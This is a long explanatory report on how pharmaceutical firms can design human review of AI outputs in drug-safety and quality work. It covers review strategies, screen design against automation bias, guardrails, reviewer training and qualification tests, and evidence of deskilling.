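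The newer analysis differs from the first on two points. In 2024, the AI's explanations made no significant difference, and neither did dividing the work between people and AI, which only three experiments had fixed in advance. In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when it explained its output, and combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These findings are tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction. The second analysis is not an independent confirmation of the first because the same three researchers ran both.

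Neither analysis singles out quality, drug-safety or complaint staff, and the results varied widely between experiments. The comparison with the better of the two also assumes that the firm could let the AI decide alone. It can't for batch release, because the law requires the quality unit's approval. Vaccaro and colleagues say that for tasks a firm may not fully automate, the useful comparison is between people with AI and people without it. On average, people do better with AI. For earlier steps, such as sorting a queue or extracting a date of birth, the firm has more choice, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the tool may do more harm than good.

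### Checking everything

If a person checks every output, they might catch even the mistakes that the tool makes with complete confidence. Checking everything is the obvious choice when an error could harm patients, the reviewer can detect it and no later step would. It also suits a new tool. CIOMS suggests starting with a high proportion of human review, then checking less often, checking fewer outputs or checking less thoroughly as results accumulate, using indicators that the firm has set beforehand.

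Full review is slow. At the earlier rate of 120 proposals a day, one reviewer would need 83 working days to check 10,000 outputs. The review can also get worse without anyone noticing, because the records look the same whether reviewers catch 90 or 50 per cent of errors. Full review is therefore worthwhile only if the firm keeps measuring that percentage.

### Checking what the tool is unsure of

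A firm can instead accept the outputs the tool is confident about and send the rest to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with untrained participants who judged online whether statements were true or false. They measured how often people were right when shown the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, and compared this with following the AI. If the AI gives a probability of 95 per cent and its estimates are well calibrated, following it is right 95 per cent of the time. If people who see that estimate are right less often, the designer should automate those cases.

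People were less accurate than the AI when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They also put less effort into those cases, but this had only a small effect on their accuracy. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, where seeing the AI's estimate barely improved their accuracy. In a second experiment, five policies performed within 1.6 percentage points of what Agarwal and colleagues had predicted.

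The best split of cases between people and AI may change as models improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy sent far fewer cases to people and was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The participants were laypeople checking facts, and the experiment scored overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show how a trained drug-safety reviewer would perform or how to treat a missed serious case. If the law requires a person to decide every case, the experiment supports showing that person the AI's estimate, which clearly improved accuracy when people made all the decisions.

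Selective review can save a lot of work if the outputs a tool marks as uncertain include most of its errors. Suppose the tool in the case-report example marks 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 140 of the 200 errors. Reviewers have more time for each case, so assume their catch rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. They miss 28 errors and introduce about nine new ones, and the 60 errors not marked as uncertain go unreviewed. That leaves 97 errors, about half as many as when reviewers checked every output with a 50 per cent catch rate.

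If only 40 of the 200 errors are among the uncertain outputs, about 178 errors are missed, including 160 in outputs that nobody checked. Language models are especially risky because they can be wrong without any reliable sign of uncertainty. Before deciding how the screen should show uncertainty, the firm must test whether the tool's errors are concentrated among the outputs it marks as uncertain.

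That testing takes expert time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a statistical method that uses experts' evaluations of AI answers to set a rule for which answers the firm releases and which go to an expert. The rule automates as much as possible while controlling the error rate among the released answers. The paper also derives the minimum expert effort any method needs to give that assurance. Even if the error rate across all released answers is acceptable, it could be much higher for a single product or for reports written by patients.

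### Checking a sample

Sampling takes the least work of any form of review, but it mainly measures how common errors are. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 outputs would contain about ten of the 200 errors, so about 190 would remain even if the reviewers caught every error in the sample. The firm would learn that the tool's error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. Sampling is enough if single errors do little harm and the firm can correct a pattern of errors afterwards, as with standard codes for drug names.

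Small samples support only weak conclusions. In the AI pipeline behind *AutoAnalysis*, for example, a second AI system from a different model family checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 10 per cent of all the papers could still contain one. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that models from different families may make similar mistakes. The same doubt applies to CIOMS's suggestion that a second model could help monitor the main one.

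A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few cases. If the tool misreads all 20 reports about a newly launched product, a 5 per cent sample has more than a one in three chance of including none of them. Firms can reduce this risk by sampling more heavily where an error would do most harm. After any change to the system, CIOMS advises giving priority to samples relevant to that change. Sampling also works well alongside selective review, because a random sample of the confident outputs lets the firm estimate how many errors it is accepting without a check.

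### Leaving the tool out

The firm may also decide not to use AI for a task. CIOMS notes that some problems in drug safety may not need AI, and that a poor tool can create more work than it saves if staff need a long time to understand and verify its outputs. It also lists withdrawing a system as a remedy when other corrections are ineffective or too costly. The case for doing without AI is strongest when an error would do serious harm and neither the reviewer nor anyone later could detect it. The EU's draft Annex 22 would rule out language models for critical manufacturing work.

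People working alone also make mistakes, and in both meta-analyses they did worse on average than people with AI. Without a triage tool, a drug-safety department may fall behind when reports surge, and a serious case left unread can miss its 15-day deadline just as a misclassified one can. The firm should therefore measure the errors and delays in its current process before rejecting the tool.

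## Designing the screen and the order of review

Once a firm has decided which outputs a person will check, it must decide what that person sees first, what else is on the screen, and what they must do before they can confirm. A vendor may already have made these choices. The experiments on these choices tested online volunteers, trainee teachers and clinicians, but not quality, drug-safety or complaint staff.

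### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's "non-serious" label before opening a case report may read the report only to confirm that label. Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's answer.

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online volunteers pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation, and it was wrong on three of every 12 scored questions. In the simple designs, the suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

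| When the suggestion was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Across all the questions, however, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57 per cent) and without it (56 per cent). A rough estimate from these averages suggests that forcing made them about five percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was right. A firm that worries mainly about missing serious cases may accept that trade-off, but it should expect reviewers to override some more suggestions that were correct.

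People rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Those who trusted and liked the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a screen. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* mentions a larger experiment on ChatGPT's answers with a similar pattern. It also quotes a commentator, Riva, who thinks professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate such friction better than consumers.

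Forcing methods may not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulation by chatbots, cites a study in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Two randomised studies of the order of review had differing results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers resisted misleading AI advice better if they judged a scenario before seeing the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosing cases scored 85 per cent with AI as a first opinion, 82 per cent with AI as a second opinion, and 75 per cent with conventional resources only. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant,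 but the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The quality of the advice probably explains much of this. The AI in the clinicians' trial scored 87 per cent by itself, so seeing its answer early usually helped, whereas the experiment with teachers focused on misleading advice. Judging first doesn't fully protect reviewers from wrong advice. In the radiography study, participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's feedback, and wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy.

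Language models make review harder because reviewers often have to check a long document instead of a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online volunteers review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for workplace writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

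People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that a prompt is better than no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of an accurate verdict than the control group. But that analysis also reversed the raw finding that people did worse on the faulty plans, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

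Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people are more encouraging. Both prompts led participants back to source material, including some they had overlooked. In drug-safety review, the main purpose of forcing is to get reviewers to return to the source material.

The extra time a review takes depends on the design. A 30-second wait on each of 120 cases takes an hour out of the working day, unless the source document is already on the screen and the reviewer reads it during the wait. Having the reviewer decide first takes longer because they have to read enough to reach a decision. This may use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

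A firm might therefore hide the AI's proposal until the reviewer has made a judgment, but only in some cases. It could choose those cases by product or type of reporter. It shouldn't hide only the "non-serious" proposals, because reviewers would soon learn that a hidden proposal means "non-serious".

### Showing an explanation

In principle, an explanation lets the reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer look well founded. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations could make people more likely to agree with an AI's advice even when it was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on written cases, and explanations did not fully offset the loss.

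Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Withholding part of the explanation to make people think is probably a poor compromise. In another study the paper cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked even better.

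This matters for case reports because a "serious" proposal is easier to check than a "non-serious" one. If the tool proposes "serious" because the patient spent two nights in hospital, and gives the page, the reviewer can confirm that in seconds. But to check a proposal of "non-serious" based on the absence of a hospital stay, the reviewer has to read the whole report, as they would without the tool. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with "non-serious" proposals, which do the most harm when they are wrong.

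Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that explanations improved average performance. That average includes cases where the AI was right, so the finding doesn't settle whether explanations help people catch errors.

### Showing how confident the tool is

A confidence figure can direct a reviewer's time to the doubtful cases, but only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. To check this, a firm groups outputs by their displayed confidence and compares each group's figure with the share that experts judge correct. It has to repeat the check when the model changes, and run it separately for distinct kinds of input, such as messages from patients.

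Showing the AI's confidence has had mixed results. It helped the laypeople in Agarwal and colleagues' study and the physicians in the trial of behavioural nudges, but made no clear difference to how many misfilled bottles the pharmacists caught. Buçinca and colleagues tested a message that gave the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and found no significant difference from an explanation alone.

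A badly calibrated confidence figure can do harm. Suppose that a tool displays 95 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 proposals. A reviewer who trusts the figure will expect about 50 errors, but if the tool is right only 80 per cent of the time, there will be about 200. Figures that are too low may encourage reviewers to change correct answers.

A displayed percentage can strongly mislead people, as it did the junior radiology residents who followed wrong cancer-risk estimates. However, those percentages described the patient's risk, not the tool's confidence.

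Language models can sound confident without showing a number, so removing an unreliable percentage from the screen would not remove that impression. Sánchez considers it plausible that their fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies he found tested this.

### Letting the tool answer "undecided"

The firm can also set the tool to propose nothing when its confidence score falls below a threshold, as the EU's draft Annex 22 suggests. Reviewers then have to judge for themselves, but only in those low-confidence cases.

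The threshold should come from a test on cases with known answers. The figures below are invented for a test on 1,000 cases.

| Confidence needed to answer | Cases left undecided | Cases answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 80% | 60 | 940 | 22 |
| 90% | 150 | 850 | 12 |
| 95% | 350 | 650 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 per cent sends people 90 more cases to review and prevents ten wrong proposals. The next increase sends them 200 more cases and prevents only three, because the tool gives its remaining errors high confidence scores. This firm would probably choose 90 per cent. It should confirm the choice on a second set of cases, since a threshold chosen for doing best on one set usually performs better there than in real use.

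A firm could set a different threshold for each answer. For example, the tool could propose "serious" at 80 per cent but "non-serious" only at 95, so that more of the potentially missed serious cases go to a person without a proposal.

Low confidence is only one reason to leave a case undecided. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of language models that assess liver injury from drugs, points out that giving a model access to records does not settle whether it should answer. A model without such records may also treat the absence of evidence as reassurance. In a case report, "the patient was not admitted" and "the report doesn't mention admission" are different findings. If the tool records both as "no", the reviewer may never ask the reporter whether the patient was admitted. A separate "not stated" value would show the difference.

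When the software marks a case "undecided", it should leave the decision field empty. If it fills in its best guess, the reviewer still has a proposal to follow.

None of the experiments above measured how "undecided" labels affect the review of the remaining cases. Reviewers might check those cases less carefully, assuming the tool has already picked out the difficult ones.

### Linking each fact to the source

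When a tool extracts details such as a date of birth, a batch number or a hospital stay, a link from each one to its source passage lets the reviewer check it with far less effort than searching a long letter. The five studies of explanations and the pharmacists' results with a reference picture suggest indirectly that such links would help, but no experiment cited here tested them.

Links to the source are most useful for catching invented facts. The software can automatically check that a quoted passage exists in the document, and a check of this kind would have caught the guidance documents that the FDA's Elsa made up.

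*Confident but unsupported* warns that a model can cite valid records but overstate what they show. For example, the tool might write "the drug caused liver injury" and link to a sentence that says only that liver enzymes rose after the second dose. A short extract can also mislead, as when "admitted to hospital" is taken from "she was never admitted to hospital". The link should therefore open the full page with the passage marked, so that the reviewer sees the words around it.

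### Showing what the tool did not use

Links and highlights lead the reviewer to what the tool found. If the tool missed a hospital stay mentioned elsewhere in the document, highlighting may draw the reviewer's attention away from it, as seems to have happened to the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study.

CIOMS illustrates explainability with a screen from the FDA's Information Visualization Platform that, according to its caption, focuses on the features that contribute positively to the classification. Such a display helps a reviewer understand the proposed classification, but if it showed only supporting features, the reviewer would have to find the evidence against it without the screen's help.

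The designer can instead mark the passages that played no part in the answer. For the customer who complained about torn packaging and an overheating battery, the screen could show the packaging sentence in grey and leave the battery sentence in normal type. This works for a short email, but in a 12-page hospital letter, most of the unused text is addresses, old test results and medical history. A reviewer who has to look at all of it will probably start to ignore the marking.

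A narrower version shows only the unused passages that contain words from a fixed list, such as "hospital", "overnight" or "convulsion". It takes less time to read but will miss a patient who writes "they kept me in", unless someone has added that phrase to the list. There seems to be no experiment on whether either version reduces omission errors.

### Guardrails for translated case reports

In a collaboration between the drug company GSK and Harvard, Hakim, Painter and colleagues built automatic checks of this kind for drug safety (*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, 2024; published in Scientific Reports in 2025). They trained a language model to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives and added three guardrails that catch or flag certain errors before anyone relies on the text.

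The model, small by today's standards, needed them. Drug-safety experts judged 73 of 210 translations clinically accurate. They found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127, and a wrong or missing reaction or outcome in 149. (The preprint's text gives slightly lower rates for some of these errors than its table does.)

| Guardrail | What it checks | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
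| Document check | Whether an incoming document resembles earlier case reports | Discards the document or flags it for review | Separated genuine from out-of-place documents fairly well (AUROC 0.80) |
| Term matching | Whether drug names and reactions appear in both the source and the translation | Colours unmatched terms and takes the case out of normal processing | Caught every invented drug name in a sample of 20 cases; missed some misspellings |
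| Word-level uncertainty | How unsure the model was about each word or part of a word | Highlights the least certain text in shades of red | More accurate translations scored as more uncertain |

The document check represents each document's content as a set of numbers, then measures how far it lies from the nearest earlier reports. The team tested it with 25 out-of-place documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUROC of 0.80 means that the check will rate a randomly chosen out-of-place document as more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80 per cent of the time. That is good enough for flagging documents but a weak basis for discarding them, because a genuine report of a strange reaction may also look unusual.

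Term matching uses GSK's own drug dictionary and MedDRA, the standard vocabulary for medical events in drug regulation. It treats a drug's trade name and generic name as a match. Hakim and colleagues class an invented drug name as a "never event", an error that a safe system must never let through. They prefer to stop such errors before human review, because a reviewer who corrects a false drug name might later remember it as true.

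The perfect result on invented names comes from only 20 cases, too few to show that the check never fails. The check could miss a misspelled drug name when the same drug also appeared with the right spelling. Reactions were harder to match than drugs. Many stayed unmatched even in the existing human translations, partly because those translations were imperfect and perhaps also because reactions often contain ordinary words. A reviewer would therefore see many false alarms on the screen.

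Matching also checks only which terms appear, not what the text says about them. In the earlier example of a rash that returned when the patient took the drug again, a summary that left out the second episode would still mention both the drug and the rash, so it would pass. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrails do not yet cover mistakes about what happened when a patient stopped or restarted a drug.

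The word-level results suggest that confidence displays can mislead reviewers. Translations that the experts considered clinically accurate had higher average uncertainty, perhaps because the model was overconfident in the cases it got wrong. A firm that sent its reviewers the most uncertain translations first would have tended to send them the more accurate ones. The red highlighting marks the least certain tenth of each text, so even a perfect translation gets some red. The team compared averages for whole cases and gave one example of the highlighting, so it is unclear how often the red words were wrong.

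The study tested the guardrails against errors that experts had already found, but did not test whether reviewers caught more of them when using the coloured screens.

### Two screens for the same case report

Take the nurse's letter that mentions a two-night hospital stay on its third page. The tool has missed the stay and proposes "non-serious".

The first screen is a list of 20 cases. The row for this one shows a two-line summary about a rash that cleared up, "Non-serious, 97%" in green and the explanation "no hospital stay identified". The letter is in another window. The reviewer can confirm with one click, or tick every row and confirm all 20. To disagree, they have to open a form, choose a reason code and write a justification, so a busy reviewer will probably confirm.

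The second screen shows one case. The letter fills the left half and opens at the first page. On the right, the reviewer answers questions about what happened to the patient, including whether the patient stayed in hospital and the page where this is recorded. The reviewer can answer "not stated". The tool's proposal appears only after the reviewer has answered the questions and chosen "serious" or "non-serious".

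The screen then links each fact the tool extracted to its place in the letter. It also shows a short list of passages the tool did not use that may bear on seriousness, with "two nights on the ward" at the top. If the reviewer's answer differs from the tool's, the reviewer makes the final choice and gives a reason from the letter, whether they keep their own answer or switch to the tool's. The screen has no button to confirm several cases at once.

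| What the second screen changes | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the proposal | Fewer wrong suggestions followed by online volunteers, and less susceptibility among trainee teachers; no benefit in the psychiatric study; no significant overall difference in the clinicians' trial |
| Facts link to the letter | Indirect, from studies in which explanations helped when checking was easy |
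| The screen lists unused passages | No test with reviewers; term matching caught invented drug names, which is a different error |
| The 97% figure is gone | Mixed results for showing confidence; removing it makes sense if the firm has not checked its calibration |
| Agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing, one case at a time | No experiment here; it removes an obvious incentive to approve |

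On the second screen, the reviewer has two chances to notice the hospital stay, once while reading and once in the list. Reading matters more, because the list may fail for the same reason the tool did.

The second screen is slower. If it raises the average time per case from four minutes to six, a reviewer finishes 80 cases in an eight-hour day instead of 120, and the department needs 50% more reviewers for the same workload. Without them, people may start entering "not stated" and "non-serious" just to reveal the proposal. A firm that cannot provide the time would do better to use the second screen only for selected products or types of report, and to be open about checking only a sample of the rest.

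## Training and qualifying reviewers

A screen that shows the hospital letter first is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know that convulsions at home can count as serious. Training has to provide such knowledge, and the firm then needs to check whether reviewers have learned it. "AI training" can mean several kinds of training, and a certificate in one is little evidence of competence in the others.

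| What the reviewer needs | In the case-report example | How a firm could check it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of AI | Language models can state something false as fluently as something true | A course and a quiz |
| Knowledge of where this tool fails | The tool often misses hospital stays that patients describe in everyday words | Questions about its known errors |
| Ability to catch its errors | The reviewer finds the overnight stay and changes "non-serious" to "serious" | A test on cases with known answers |

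The literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerned the first row, and a firm could meet it even if its staff had never caught an error.

### What ISPE and CIOMS recommend

Writing in ISPE's magazine, Stockton and colleagues name critical thinking, AI literacy and data understanding as the key competencies. They use "AI literacy" to mean a basic grasp of how AI methods work, how to use them and where they fit. Data understanding covers where data come from and what may be wrong with them. Most of this is general knowledge, though a reviewer who knows that a tool was trained on doctors' letters may guess that it will perform poorly on patients' messages. For case intake, they also want firms to monitor how well human verification works, which may show that staff need more training on the AI's limits. They do not describe a test that reviewers must pass before starting.

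CIOMS says more about training on the particular tool. Staff should learn what the software does internally, how to evaluate its output critically, and where its known limitations call for a human decision. The firm should document and evaluate the training. To combat automation bias, CIOMS also suggests having staff assess simulated "false positive outputs" in a training environment. That would exercise the ability in the last row of the table, but the CIOMS chapters on risk and human oversight set no pass mark.

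Read literally, the suggestion is also too narrow for the case-report example, because it would leave out serious cases marked "non-serious".

A firm that has tested its tool already has the material for the second row. It can sort the cases the tool got wrong by what seems to have caused the errors, and show reviewers the source documents. The firm needs to update this list of errors whenever the model changes.

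### Warning people compared with letting them meet a failure

Some of the most direct evidence on training comes from an experiment by psychologists in Berlin, in which engineering students ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The students could check its diagnoses against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

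*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared two ways of preparing people for failures of a diagnostic aid. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for about half of the students. For the others, it failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each practice unit how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid failed to announce two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

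| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met silent failures in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with silent failures greatly reduced omission errors at the first failure. By the second, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. That failure was harmless in a spacecraft simulation, but a drug safety reviewer who learned the same way would have missed a serious case.

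Commission errors did not fall. The students who had experienced silent failures looked at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 in the other group. But once the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify it.

An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse pattern. Trainees who saw wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a tool is unreliable and keep trusting the others, which is sensible if the others are reliable. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function.

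For the case-report tool, this means practising with wrong labels and with relevant passages that the tool has left unmarked. A reviewer who has practised only with wrong labels may learn to question a "non-serious" label but still read only the highlighted text.

The 2008 comparison had only 23 usable participants, so its percentages rest on about ten people per group. A larger experiment with 88 students, reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in *Misuse of automation*, gives better evidence on wrong diagnoses. The researchers again warned everybody to cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier experience of a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one (4.5 per cent).

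The effect lasted for the whole session, which for some students meant two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. Their trust in the aid slowly rose again during that time, but they kept checking about 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no failure. The checking did not measurably slow them down. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether a failure seen in training still affects a reviewer six months later.

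### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Telling reviewers to open the source document will not prevent every commission error. In an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. When questioned straight afterwards, four of the five seemed to have little or no awareness of what those readings had shown. A person may also notice the contradiction and follow the aid anyway.

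A log showing that the reviewer opened the letter and scrolled to page three is weak evidence that they read it. In training, a supervisor can ask the reviewer what is in the letter about hospital care before they discuss the label. A reviewer who cannot answer has not checked the letter properly, even if they opened every page.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results agree if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students still made errors after encountering a failure. But a fall from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent would still be worthwhile, and it is some evidence that training helps, at least over a few hours.

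The participants were paid students learning an unfamiliar simulation, and a safety reviewer with ten years of experience may respond differently. The trial in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it doesn't show what a literacy course adds. Present evidence gives a firm more reason to spend an afternoon teaching reviewers about its tool's real mistakes than to warn them again that AI can be wrong.

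### How visual inspectors qualify

Manufacturers of injectable medicines already have to establish whether a person can spot rare defects. People who inspect vials by eye usually qualify on a set of vials of known condition. Most are good, and the rest, often real production rejects, have defects such as cracks, particles or incorrect fill levels. The inspector checks them without knowing which are defective, under the same lighting and at the same pace as on the production line.

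The firm counts the defective vials that the inspector passed and the good ones that the inspector rejected. It needs the second count because an inspector could catch every defect by rejecting every vial. Firms normally allow fewer misses for dangerous defects, such as a crack that could let in microbes, than for minor ones, such as a scratch on the glass.

Some defects are so faint that even good inspectors often miss them. One way to decide whether a vial belongs in the set is to have several experienced inspectors examine it repeatedly and to count it as defective only if they reject it most of the time.

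### Adapting the method to case reports

The same method can test the reviewer who confirms a tool's classification of a case as "serious" or "non-serious". A vial inspector can take the test without a tool, but this reviewer must take it with the tool's proposals on the screen. Otherwise the test measures only whether they can classify cases, not whether a wrong proposal would mislead them.

Reviewers are worth testing both without the tool and with it, for example by having them classify 20 cases alone and then review 100 with the tool. A reviewer who does badly on the first part needs to learn the seriousness criteria, while one who does well alone but accepts wrong proposals needs practice on cases the tool gets wrong. In the Berlin experiment, the 88 students similarly had to pass a test of finding faults by hand before they could take part.

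The 100 cases might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, as no regulator has set any.

| Proposal on the screen | Cases | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "non-serious" | 20 | Corrects at least 18 |
| Wrongly "serious" | 10 | Corrects at least 7 |
| Right | 70 | Changes no more than 2 |

**Choosing the cases.** The wrong proposals should mostly be real errors the tool made in testing, because errors a trainer invents may be too obvious. Of the 20 wrong "non-serious" proposals, some should come from misreading a passage the tool marked, and others from overlooking a relevant passage. The set should include both patients' messages and doctors' letters, and a few correct proposals that look wrong at first, such as "serious" for a patient who had convulsions but never went to hospital. None of the cases should have appeared in training.

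To set the correct answers for the reviewers' test, two experienced assessors can classify each case from the source document without seeing the tool's proposal, and a third can decide where they disagree. They should record the passage and the legal criterion behind each answer. Stockton and colleagues caution that people's labels can be inaccurate or subjective, and the "important medical event" criterion leaves plenty of room for both. If the assessors cannot agree on a case after discussing it, it is better used for teaching than for the test. They must also judge only what the reviewer can see. For example, if a hospital stay is mentioned only in a follow-up letter, they should not classify the first report as serious because of it.

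**Setting the pass mark.** The pass mark depends on what the firm expects the review to achieve. If its risk assessment assumes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the cases the AI wrongly proposes as "non-serious", they should have to catch roughly that share to pass. A firm could also fail anyone who misses a death or a life-threatening event, just as it would fail an inspector who missed a cracked vial.

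The number of wrong proposals in the test matters as much as the pass mark. The next table shows how likely reviewers of different ability are to pass, assuming all the wrong proposals are equally hard to catch.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Catches at least 4 of 5 | Catches at least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 92% |
| 90% | 92% | 68% |
| 80% | 74% | 21% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |

More than half of reviewers who miss three in ten errors would pass a test with five errors. Almost none of them would pass a test with 20 errors, but about a third of reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors would fail it by chance. The firm can give those who fail a second test on fresh cases, but it should limit the number of attempts because each one also gives weak reviewers another chance to pass.

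The test also limits how many correct proposals a reviewer may change. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1 per cent of correct proposals would pass that part of the test about 97 per cent of the time. One who changes 5.9 per cent, the pharmacists' rate with the better version of their tool, would pass about 21 per cent of the time.

At four minutes a case, the two parts take eight hours, so it makes sense to spread them over several days of ordinary work.

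A firm could start by retesting reviewers every year, as the EU's guidelines advise for visual inspectors. It should also retest them when the vendor changes the model, when the tool starts handling a new kind of report, and after a long absence. Each round needs fresh cases, since reviewers may well remember last year's.

A pass is still weaker evidence of everyday performance than it appears, because the reviewer knows it is a test and 30 per cent of the proposals are wrong, far more than in a real queue. The test is more useful for identifying people who cannot catch the errors even when they are trying. Adding known errors to routine work can measure performance under more normal conditions.

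### Endoscopists before and after AI

Reviewers may lose their skill after they qualify. Bainbridge (1983) argued that when an operator in an industrial control room has to take over from an automatic system, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people who had used the most highly automated aid had problems when they returned to manual work.

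The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. The centres then used the tool on some days and switched it off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

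In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after it arrived, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from the rate before the tool arrived.

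The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. One large change was the number of colonoscopies, which rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, freeing the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could significantly affect detection.

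The patients also differed. After the tool arrived, a larger share were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the patients were also slightly younger and may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, perhaps partly because their earlier rates had been unusually high and then returned to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

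Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after exposure to AI, and Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. That seems right, because the fall is big enough to take seriously, but one uncontrolled comparison of 19 doctors cannot establish that AI caused it.

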